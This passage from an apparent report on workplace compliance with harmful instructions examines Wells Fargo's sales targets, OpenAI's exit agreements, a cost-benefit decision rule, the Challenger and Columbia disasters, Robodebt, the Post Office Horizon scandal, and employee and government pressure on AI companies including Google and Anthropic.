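Branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers who had not asked for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of accounts at up to 2.1 million and says the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations. Some managers told staff to sell products that customers didn't need. But staff committed much of the misconduct to meet targets, without anyone telling them to open false accounts.

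Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, describes how the sales targets worked. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Those who missed their targets risked a poor review, humiliation, a transfer or dismissal. Some managers phoned subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed a gauntlet and made each manager run through it to a whiteboard and report a sales figure.

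Staff who broke the rules most often blamed the pressure to sell rather than the bonuses, which would mean that qR mattered more to them than B in the decision rule. They had a reason to say this, because pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed. The investigators also could not establish how many people lost their jobs for missing targets. But the explanation is plausible, because $800 a quarter is small compared with a salary. The directors thought the bonuses contributed too.

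The timing also suggests that the targets contributed to the misconduct. Allegations rose from 2007 until late 2013, as the targets became harder to meet. The share of new accounts into which customers put more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. After the bank slowed the growth of the targets in 2013, allegations fell, and by 2016 customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. However, the bank also began to police sales more closely around that time, after a newspaper exposed the practice in Los Angeles, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to easier targets and how much to closer checks.

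The bank also dismissed about 5,300 employees for cheating, so a banker could lose her job either for missing the target or for faking sales to meet it. R and S were about the same size, so her choice depended largely on which punishment seemed more likely. Managers could see her sales every day, but they would have had to ask a customer whether he had wanted a third account. When the bank began to track whether customers put money into new accounts, some employees secretly moved money in from the customers' other accounts or briefly deposited their own.

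Senior managers at Wells Fargo tended to blame a few bad employees. Yet in 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who later headed its retail bank, wrote to a colleague that if a bank rewards staff for sales per day alone, "you are asking for trouble". The alleged target at UnitedHealth and the savings targets behind Robodebt carry a similar risk.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units whose value depends on the company's value. Employees earn it over time and usually regard the vested portion as theirs. In a private company, they may have to wait years for a chance to sell it.

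In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to a passage from the report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. People who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide whether to sign, and Vox reported that most did. When one former employee declined and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future sales of equity. He would still own his units but might never be able to turn them into cash.

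Vox also found a clause that could affect employees who had no plans to leave. It allowed the company that held their equity to cancel, at its sole discretion, the vested equity of anyone OpenAI dismissed. An engineer who knew about the clause would have had to consider that she might lose her vested shares as well as her job if she refused an instruction. No public account describes anyone who complied for this reason, and many employees may not have known about the clause.

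Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, resigned and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He remained free to criticise OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

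OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo pointed out that his signature was on some of the documents that allowed it. Five days later the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would also remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release people who had already signed, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says this freed "a majority" of them.

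If Altman was right that OpenAI never took back any equity, people signed because of a threat the company never carried out. A letter warning that equity is at stake can be enough to raise q. OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report, so the threat may also have depended on former employees keeping quiet about it.

Other restrictions remained in dispute. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin describes a separate letter to the American securities regulator alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblowing reward. OpenAI says it has since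 corrected the agreements.

### Equity at AI companies since 2024

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had never tied vested equity to a promise not to criticise it. He said Anthropic had put such promises in its standard severance agreements, but was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Little is public about the terms that Google, Meta and xAI now offer people who leave.

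Even without such terms, unvested equity gives people a reason to stay. Researcher Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, researchers who had left other companies over safety had typically worked there for years and already owned their shares.

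Coxon was not refusing an instruction. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but feared what commercial pressure would lead the industry to do. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made it easier to give up the Anthropic shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes posts in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His criticism of OpenAI carries some weight because he would lose money if the company's value fell.

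Former employees who can't sell their vested equity have the same conflict of interest. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued. Someone in that position who publicly reports a serious danger at the company may lose money, even if no contract forbids the disclosure.

### A worked example

With the terms rearranged, the decision rule gives the largest moral cost at which a person still complies:

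**M < B + qR − pS**

Suppose an engineer's manager tells her to remove a safety check that she believes protects users from serious injury. The figures here are invented. She would get no bonus for doing it, so B = 0. If she refuses, she thinks there is an even chance (q = 0.5) that she will lose her job and equity worth $2 million. If she complies, she sees a 2% chance (p = 0.02) of a $500,000 penalty. The expected cost of refusing is $1 million and the expected penalty for complying is $10,000, so she complies unless avoiding the moral wrong is worth more than $990,000 to her.

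Now suppose her company can't take away vested equity, so she would lose only $200,000 in pay and unvested shares. Suppose also that she puts the chance of losing it at 0.3. The expected cost of refusing falls to $60,000 and the threshold to $50,000. The last two rows of the table each change one figure in the first case.

| Invented case | q | R | p | S | Complies unless M exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
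| Vested equity at risk | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.02 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Vested equity safe | 0.3 | $200,000 | 0.02 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| First case, but a penalty for complying is far more likely | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.5 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| First case, but punishment for refusing is unlikely | 0.05 | $2 million | 0.02 | $500,000 | $90,000 |

Making the penalty for complying 25 times as likely lowers the threshold by only about a quarter, because the engineer has much more to lose by refusing. With these figures, a company that wanted its engineers to refuse harmful instructions would achieve more by protecting their equity than by warning them about lawsuits.

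The example assigns a dollar value to moral cost, but some people would not remove the check for any sum. It also treats moral cost as independent of the money, but someone with $2 million at stake has a strong motive to decide that the check was unnecessary. She might never feel that she had traded her principles for shares. The example also omits the possibility that she would stall, or leave quietly with her vested equity and let someone else remove the check.

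The arithmetic also gives every dollar equal weight, whoever loses it. Economists often assume instead that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so the effect of a loss depends on the share of wealth lost. On that assumption, losing 85% of one's wealth, as Kokotajlo risked doing, lowers well-being by ln(1/0.15), or about 1.9. Losing $2 million out of $10 million, or 20%, lowers it by ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The two losses are about the same in dollars, but the first lowers well-being more than eight times as much.

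### Contractors, data workers and visa holders

By the same reasoning, a worker with no savings may find it harder to refuse than a well-paid engineer, even though the worker's R would be far smaller in dollars. A data labeller who supports a family on a few dollars a day could lose almost all her income if the work stopped.

A labeller on an online platform may be free to skip a task but can't always tell whether she will be penalised for it. If the platform sends her less work the following week, it may be punishing her or may have fewer orders. An engineer who is dismissed at least knows it and can hire a lawyer. Labellers' uncertainty could make them more reluctant to skip tasks than the actual risk warrants.

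Contractors with better pay often have weak protection too. A client can end a contractor's assignment without formally dismissing anyone, which makes it hard to prove that a refusal was the reason. But contractors seldom own equity in the client, so they avoid the largest loss in the worked example. A freelancer with several clients may be able to drop one quite easily, while a contractor who depends on a single client is in a much weaker position.

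Luskin says that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill from May 2025, would cover independent contractors and prevent employers from making workers sign away their rights. In June 2026, senators proposed adding a version of it to a defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues describe that version's cover for contractors as an improvement. Congress had passed neither version when they wrote in August. Both mainly protect people who report dangers, so a contractor who only declined a task might gain little from them.

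Staff on employer-sponsored visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A well-known AI researcher may receive offers within days, but a software tester with children at an American school might fear that two months is too short.

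However, in 2019 the economists Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found that skilled workers on temporary visas chose to change employers about as often as similar Americans, and that they moved more once they had permanent residence. But people who choose to move can usually arrange the new job before leaving the old one, whereas someone who refuses an instruction may have to start looking after being dismissed. No study appears to have compared how often visa holders, contractors and permanent staff refuse harmful instructions, so the claim that visa holders and contractors comply more is inferred from what they stand to lose.

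## How an organisation's past shapes compliance

A contractor or visa holder who is considering refusing an instruction has to guess how the employer will react, and the best guide is usually how it treated the last person who refused. An organisation's past can also affect whether staff see a reason to refuse, because people who have done something for years without trouble may no longer think of it as risky or wrong.

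### How small departures become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It was a cold morning, and rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the seals. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying.

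Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, the damage exceeded what the design allowed for, but the shuttle survived, and in its formal review before each flight NASA came to treat the damage as something engineers understood and could tolerate. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers also tried fixes such as a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

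The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, all 24 would still have ended safely about 38% of the time (0.96 to the power of 24).

Vaughan thought tight schedules and budgets also contributed, by making it routine to trade safety against cost. She thought scattered knowledge of the problem, which she called structural secrecy, contributed too. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's note on the book, describes knowledge held in separate silos, with a tendency towards secrecy inside each one.

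Some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had not come to see the damage as normal. The night before the launch, they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers overruled it. According to Columbia Magazine, the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade NASA. After years of accepting the damage, managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe rather than proof that it was safe. So normalisation better explains why the managers rejected the advice than why the engineers gave way.

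In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had come to accept that too. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the accident report's chapter comparing the two accidents, which uses the idea of "history as cause". The second accident is therefore not an independent test of her theory, although NASA had a chance to learn from the first.

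Experiments give some support to the idea of gradual change. *Rotten apples, bad barrels and sticky situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on misconduct at work and cites a pooled analysis of 137 experiments. The analysis suggests that people behave less ethically when dishonesty grows in small steps, much as Milgram's participants raised the shocks one switch at a time. About three quarters of the experiments used students, and none lasted for years.

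Normalisation can lower two terms in the decision rule. M falls because the act no longer seems wrong or dangerous. If nobody faced consequences for the earlier departures, people will also lower their estimate of p, the chance of being held to account.

### What happened to earlier objectors

New employees estimate q, the chance that refusing will bring punishment, mostly from what they see happen to colleagues. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior manager at the launch site, refused to sign the approval for Challenger's launch. He later told a presidential commission about the engineers' objections, and Thiokol took away most of his responsibilities. After members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the joint that had failed. A colleague could conclude that objectors get demoted, or that they are safe when Congress is paying attention.

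In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees about speaking up at work. 85% of them said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important problem with their bosses, and the most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker. The sample is small, and the problems were mostly ordinary, such as a colleague's poor performance. But people evidently have beliefs about what will happen to them if they object, and few can have tested those beliefs by objecting themselves.

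Those views could easily be too pessimistic. Suppose ten people object in a year, eight persuade their managers in private, and two lose their jobs. Colleagues who hear only about the two may think objectors are always punished, when the true rate is 20%. Public dismissals, such as Google's firing of staff who protested against a contract with Israel, are especially easy to remember. Colleagues can also underestimate the risk, because an employer that pays objectors to leave quietly hides its punishments.

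Staff also learn from what happens to people who do wrong. Barends and colleagues describe a randomised study in which top performers got away with unethical conduct more easily than low performers, especially where targets mattered a lot. If an organisation forgives its best salespeople for cheating, other staff learn that anyone who brings in enough money is unlikely to be punished.

This mechanism has less direct evidence than the other two. No experiment appears to have taken two similar workplaces, let staff see an objector punished in one and thanked in the other, and then given everyone a harmful instruction.

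### Which reasons count

An organisation's ethical climate is its staff's shared understanding of what counts as right conduct there. Researchers usually distinguish three types. In an egoistic climate, people look after their own interests or the company's. In a benevolent climate, they care about others, and in a principled climate, they follow rules.

Suppose an engineer tells a meeting that a fraud model wrongly flags people who have recently moved house. In an egoistic climate, her colleagues will probably ask what a delay would cost; in a benevolent one, who is losing benefits; and in a principled one, what the law requires. Her finding may change the decision only if it gives them the kind of reason they are used to accepting.

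In 2006 Kelly Martin and John Cullen combined 44 studies of ethical climate. In their results, as reported by Barends and colleagues, dysfunctional behaviour was more common in egoistic climates (a correlation of 0.22). It was less common in caring climates (-0.14) and in climates based on company rules (-0.17) or on law and professional codes (-0.15). These relationships are weak, and the largest accounts for about 5% of the variation in behaviour.

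Managers probably influence a unit's ethical climate. Mayer, Kuenzi and Greenbaum (2010), in *Examining the link between ethical leadership and employee misconduct*, studied 1,525 employees and their supervisors in 300 units of various organisations. Their results were consistent with ethical leaders creating an ethical climate, which then reduces misconduct. But a correlation can't show which came first, since low misconduct in a unit may also make its leader look good.

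A principled climate isn't a complete defence against harmful instructions, because some harmful instructions are lawful. An official who has learned to check only whether a scheme is approved may carry out a cruel one without hesitation. Treviño, Haidt and Filabi (2018) argue in *Regulating for ethical culture* that regulators who want to improve a company's culture have to measure it. A regulator who measured only how well staff follow rules would not identify that official as a risk.

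### Comparing people, issues and organisations

In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño published a meta-analysis of what predicts unethical choices at work, covering 136 samples and 43,914 people. They sorted the predictors into "bad apples" (traits of the person), "bad cases" (features of the issue) and "bad barrels" (features of the organisation). The table shows some of the correlations, as given by Barends and colleagues. A positive number means that unethical choices were more common when the predictor was higher.

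| Type | Predictor | Correlation with unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative outlook) | 0.27 |
| Person | More advanced moral reasoning | -0.16 |
| Person | Belief that outside forces control one's life | 0.13 |
| Issue | Agreement among peers that the act is wrong | -0.34 |
| Organisation | Ethical climate, three types | between 0.14 and 0.31 in size; positive only for the egoistic type |
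| Organisation | Having a code of conduct | 0.07 in size |
| Organisation | Enforcing the code | 0.41 in size, with fewer unethical choices |

Kish-Gephart and her colleagues later corrected some figures, including these values for codes, but the contrast is still large. Having a code makes almost no difference, while staff report clearly better conduct when they believe their employer enforces its code. That fits the idea that people judge an organisation by what it has done.

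None of the three groups of factors predicts much better than the others. Even enforcement accounts for only about 17% of the variation, and Machiavellianism accounts for about 7%. Age and sex mattered little once the researchers took other factors into account. Character seems to matter more here than in the obedience experiments described earlier, perhaps because these studies measured traits more closely related to ethics than those in general personality tests.

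The main weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from questionnaires. Many studies asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. The same person often described both the workplace and their own conduct, and someone who has cheated has a reason to say that everyone there cheats. This would make an organisation's climate look more important than it is. Self-reports can also hide a real effect, because people who behave badly may not admit it. Kish-Gephart and her colleagues were surprised to find that several factors predicted actual behaviour better than they predicted intentions, so the questionnaire results may not all be exaggerated.

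Experiments avoid some of these problems. In the analysis of 137 experiments, monitoring people reduced unethical behaviour by 0.84 standard deviations, and reminding them of moral standards by 0.43. But most participants were students who could cheat for small sums.

Most of the research also concerns misconduct in general, including theft and lying for personal gain, rather than obedience to a harmful instruction, which may have different predictors. In two studies by Barends and colleagues, people high in authoritarianism were more likely to resist a supervisor's unethical request, perhaps because they cared about rules. But in Caspar's Rwandan experiment, participants who scored higher on submission to authority refused less often. A person who respects authority may refuse a boss who breaks the law but obey an experimenter who seems entitled to give the order.

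### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it after a change of government in 2022. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, developed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and the law behind it.

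The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the department would demand some of her benefits back. Some demands covered periods as far back as 2010, so people had to find very old payslips.

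A June 2014 minute from Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) described the robodebt scheme without mentioning any legal obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that income averaging did not accord with the law. Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the royal commission that the advice was "black and white" and that the proposal needed to change substantially, SBS reported. A DSS lawyer testified that her department had not shared the advice with DHS.

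The objection still reached DHS, which told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a February 2015 brief that DSS thought the scheme would need new legislation. The submission that went to a Cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the submission. There were 51 social services proposals for that year's budget, and the scheme was part of one of them, so ministers were unlikely to discover the problem themselves.

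The government expected the scheme to save about A$1.2 billion. Once those savings were in the budget, anyone who stopped the scheme would have left a shortfall for someone else to cover. Morrison had also said publicly that Australia needed a strong "welfare cop on the beat", so officials knew what kind of proposal he wanted. Holmes wrote in the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she was struck by how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

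Some staff did object. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, wrote to Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, to explain that people were receiving demands for money they didn't owe, but the scheme continued. When welfare recipients complained in the press, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, used information about recipients to discourage further criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of power. Staff who followed the news could see how the government treated people who complained.

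Others objected at first and then gave way. In 2017, DSS produced a second piece of legal advice that was more favourable to the scheme. Holmes found that the advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining Robodebt at the time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and after that anyone with doubts could tell themselves that an independent body had examined it.

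Outside consultants and lawyers didn't stop the scheme either. In 2017 DHS paid the consulting firm PwC about A$850,000 to help with operational problems. PwC drafted a report but never delivered a final version. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and DSS left it as a draft. A client can keep bad news off file by not asking for the final version, and a firm that wants more work has little reason to insist on delivering it.

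In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, nearly five years after DSS lawyers had said much the same. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone, cancelled debts based on it and repaid the money. By then it had pursued hundreds of thousands of people. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

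Officials may have continued with the scheme partly because averaging income wasn't new. Staff had sometimes used it in individual cases when they could not get better records, and officials later defended the scheme as long-standing practice. Averaging became the main method without anyone having to propose a new way of calculating income. The old system had dealt with about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated one could start that many in a week.

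The officials also had little to fear from complying. Campbell went on to head two other departments before the Royal Commission reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but not by the other four people it investigated, including Campbell and Morrison. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation couldn't be used in a criminal trial. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct, but she had already resigned.

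### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began to install an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Errors in the system made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes how some people had to repay small sums and others wrongly went to prison.

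Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew about its faults from the beginning. David McDonnell, a developer, told the inquiry that in the late 1990s he had warned managers the code for branch accounts was so poor that it should be rewritten. The managers decided to keep repairing it. Support staff recorded the bugs they found in a log of known errors, and some staff could change a branch's data remotely without telling the sub-postmaster. In 2024 Paul Patterson, a Fujitsu director, told the inquiry that all parties had known about bugs from the start.

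The Post Office had less detailed knowledge, but enough to raise doubts. Volume 1 of the inquiry's report, as quoted in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025), concludes that a number of senior and junior Post Office employees knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors. According to the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that the system could not make errors.

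Very little of this reached the courts. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped build Horizon, defended the system as an expert witness. In 2010 he gave evidence against Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office, concluded in 2013 that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry* reports that he also thought bugs were fixed quickly and continued to defend Horizon's overall reliability.

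His explanation could be an excuse, but normalisation would lead an engineer to believe much the same thing. People who maintain software expect bugs and see a fixed bug as a sign that the process works. An engineer who regards bugs as routine may not think to mention that the system has shown false losses before, even though a jury needs to know this when deciding whether a woman stole £74,000.

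English law made it easier to leave them out. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters had to find that evidence in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Many pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison, and each conviction then made Horizon look more reliable, just as safe returns had done for the shuttle. In Australia, people who repaid debts they didn't owe could likewise make the debts look real.

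A few of the people involved spoke up. McDonnell objected internally. Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support specialist, gave evidence for the Post Office in a civil case against the sub-postmaster Lee Castleton. After he lost, she wrote an internal note criticising how Fujitsu had handled the case. The Post Office stopped using Jenkins as a witness because of Clarke's advice, but did not tell Misra why.

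The best-known insider was Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004. He told the BBC about the bugs and the remote access in 2015, and later testified in the sub-postmasters' case against the Post Office. Fujitsu could not fire him for speaking out because he had already left.

People outside Fujitsu had good reason to think that objecting would hurt them. The Post Office ended Alan Bates's contract in 2003 after he disputed his branch's losses. In 2012 it hired the accountants Second Sight to investigate Horizon, then dismissed them in 2015 while they were still reporting problems. Bates and more than 500 others won their case in 2019, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

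Volume 1 of the inquiry's report covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and leaves the question of who was responsible to later volumes. But TechMarketView (2025) quotes Williams as saying the sub-postmasters were victims of "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals at the Post Office and Fujitsu and by the two institutions.

### The two cases by predictor

| Predictor | Robodebt | Horizon |
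|---|---|---|
| Authority and cause | Ministers wanted savings and a tougher line on welfare | The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable |
| Exposure | Front-line staff dealt with people in debt; senior officials mostly saw totals | Support staff saw errors but rarely met sub-postmasters |
| Accountability | Officials answered mainly to ministers, and the Ombudsman received misleading answers | Fujitsu answered to the Post Office, and courts presumed the computer was right |
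| Incentives | The savings were already in the budget | Fujitsu had a valuable contract, and a rewrite would have been expensive |
| Institutional history | Staff had used averaging before | Years of repaired bugs and successful prosecutions |

Accountability seems to be the clearest common factor. In both cases, the people who knew most answered to someone who wanted the system to continue. The only people with a strong interest in proving the system wrong were those it had harmed, and they didn't have the records.

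Exposure to the harm predicts behaviour less reliably. Taylor and Roll were close to the errors and objected, while the people with the power to stop the systems mostly saw summaries. But many other front-line staff at DHS sent out debt notices, and Post Office investigators who interviewed frightened sub-postmasters face to face went on prosecuting them. The investigators presumably thought the sub-postmasters were thieves who deserved it.

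The cases also differ in what people knew. Some DSS officials had advice in writing that averaging was unlawful, so they had little excuse for a low h (their own estimate of the chance of harm). A Fujitsu engineer could know about 20 bugs without knowing whether any of them had affected a particular branch, and could keep h low by not asking.

### What carries over to AI

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon was AI in the modern sense. Robodebt used a rule that anyone could check with a calculator, and Horizon was conventional software with bugs that engineers could find, reproduce and repair. But the pressures around them don't depend on the technology. A government can also budget for the savings it expects from an AI system, leave legal advice as a draft, and make people prove that the system's output is wrong.

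Engineers may find it harder to object to a model that learns from data than to conventional software. When Horizon doubled a transaction, an engineer could in principle show the fault to a court. A fraud model may wrongly flag one person in ten even if its code has no faults, and nobody may be able to explain why it flagged a particular person. An engineer who thinks an output is harmful then has to argue from statistics, and colleagues can reply that every model makes mistakes.

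Deviance may become normal more easily with AI systems than it did with the space shuttle. The shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the first damage broke a clear expectation. But everyone expects a model to make some errors, so a team that accepts a 5% error rate this year can accept 6% next year without breaking a clear expectation, unless it wrote down a limit before it started.

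AI can also make the harm easier to prove. Developers usually test a model on cases where they know the right answer, so they have an error rate before anyone uses the model. Nobody at DHS needed to produce an error rate. An official who has read that 10% of a model's accusations are false can't later claim that the errors were isolated, although an organisation that understands this may decide not to run the test.

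The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is somewhat closer to AI. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff should check. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should pay compensation. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Much of the harm came from harsh rules and from how officials treated the families, so even this case gives limited evidence about machine learning.

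### Objections that worked

Inquiries study organisations after something has gone badly wrong. They can reconstruct who knew what in great detail, but they can't show how often the same conditions lead to harm. Suppose investigators find that managers ignored an internal warning in 9 out of 10 scandals. If managers also ignored warnings in 90 out of 100 similar projects that turned out fine, knowing that a warning was ignored doesn't help predict which projects will end in scandal.

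Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows the outcome will pick out the one email, among thousands about a system, that turned out to be right. The people who received it may also have received 50 warnings that came to nothing. Witnesses have reason to claim either that they never understood the problem or that they tried to stop it, depending on what the surviving documents show.

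An objection that works early rarely becomes public, because there is usually no scandal or inquiry. A lawyer at another department may have stopped a scheme like Robodebt with a single email that nobody had a reason to publish. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is a rare exception. As a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and 1961, she repeatedly refused to approve the drug despite pressure from the company seeking to sell it. She became famous because thousands of babies were born with severe defects in countries that had approved it.

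## AI companies and their staff under government pressure

Kelsey, a government official, withstood pressure from a company. Several AI companies have faced pressure from governments that want their models for uses that some employees, and in one case the chief executive, think too dangerous. In these cases the company is the agent. B is the contract, R is whatever a government can do to a supplier that refuses, and M depends on the consciences of the few managers who decide. Their staff must then choose whether to go along with the decision.

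### Google in 2018 and 2024

Google employees who opposed Project Maven petitioned the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the workforce, eventually signed, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

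This is the clearest case of staff changing what an AI company did, but conditions were unusually favorable to them. The contract was worth only millions of dollars at first, and Google could let it expire without breaking it. The government didn't threaten to punish the company. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the protest affected who built the software more than whether it was built. In February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

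In a smaller protest in 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", which isolates computers from outside networks. Bloomberg reported that Google needed the feature to win sensitive government contracts and postponed it after the engineers refused. These engineers had leverage that most signatories lacked, because the contracts depended on specific work that they knew how to do.

In 2024 staff protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April Google employees occupied offices in New York and California for most of a day, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people that week and more the next, and the contract continued. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid said about 50 people were dismissed in total, including some who had only been standing nearby. Google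 said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in disruptive activity. It also said that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

The protesters in 2024 were fewer and more disruptive, and the contract was far larger and harder to leave. Israeli officials said in 2021 that its terms barred the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. A customer who expects staff to object can reduce their leverage in advance through contract terms that make it harder for the company to give in to them.

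### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

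Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

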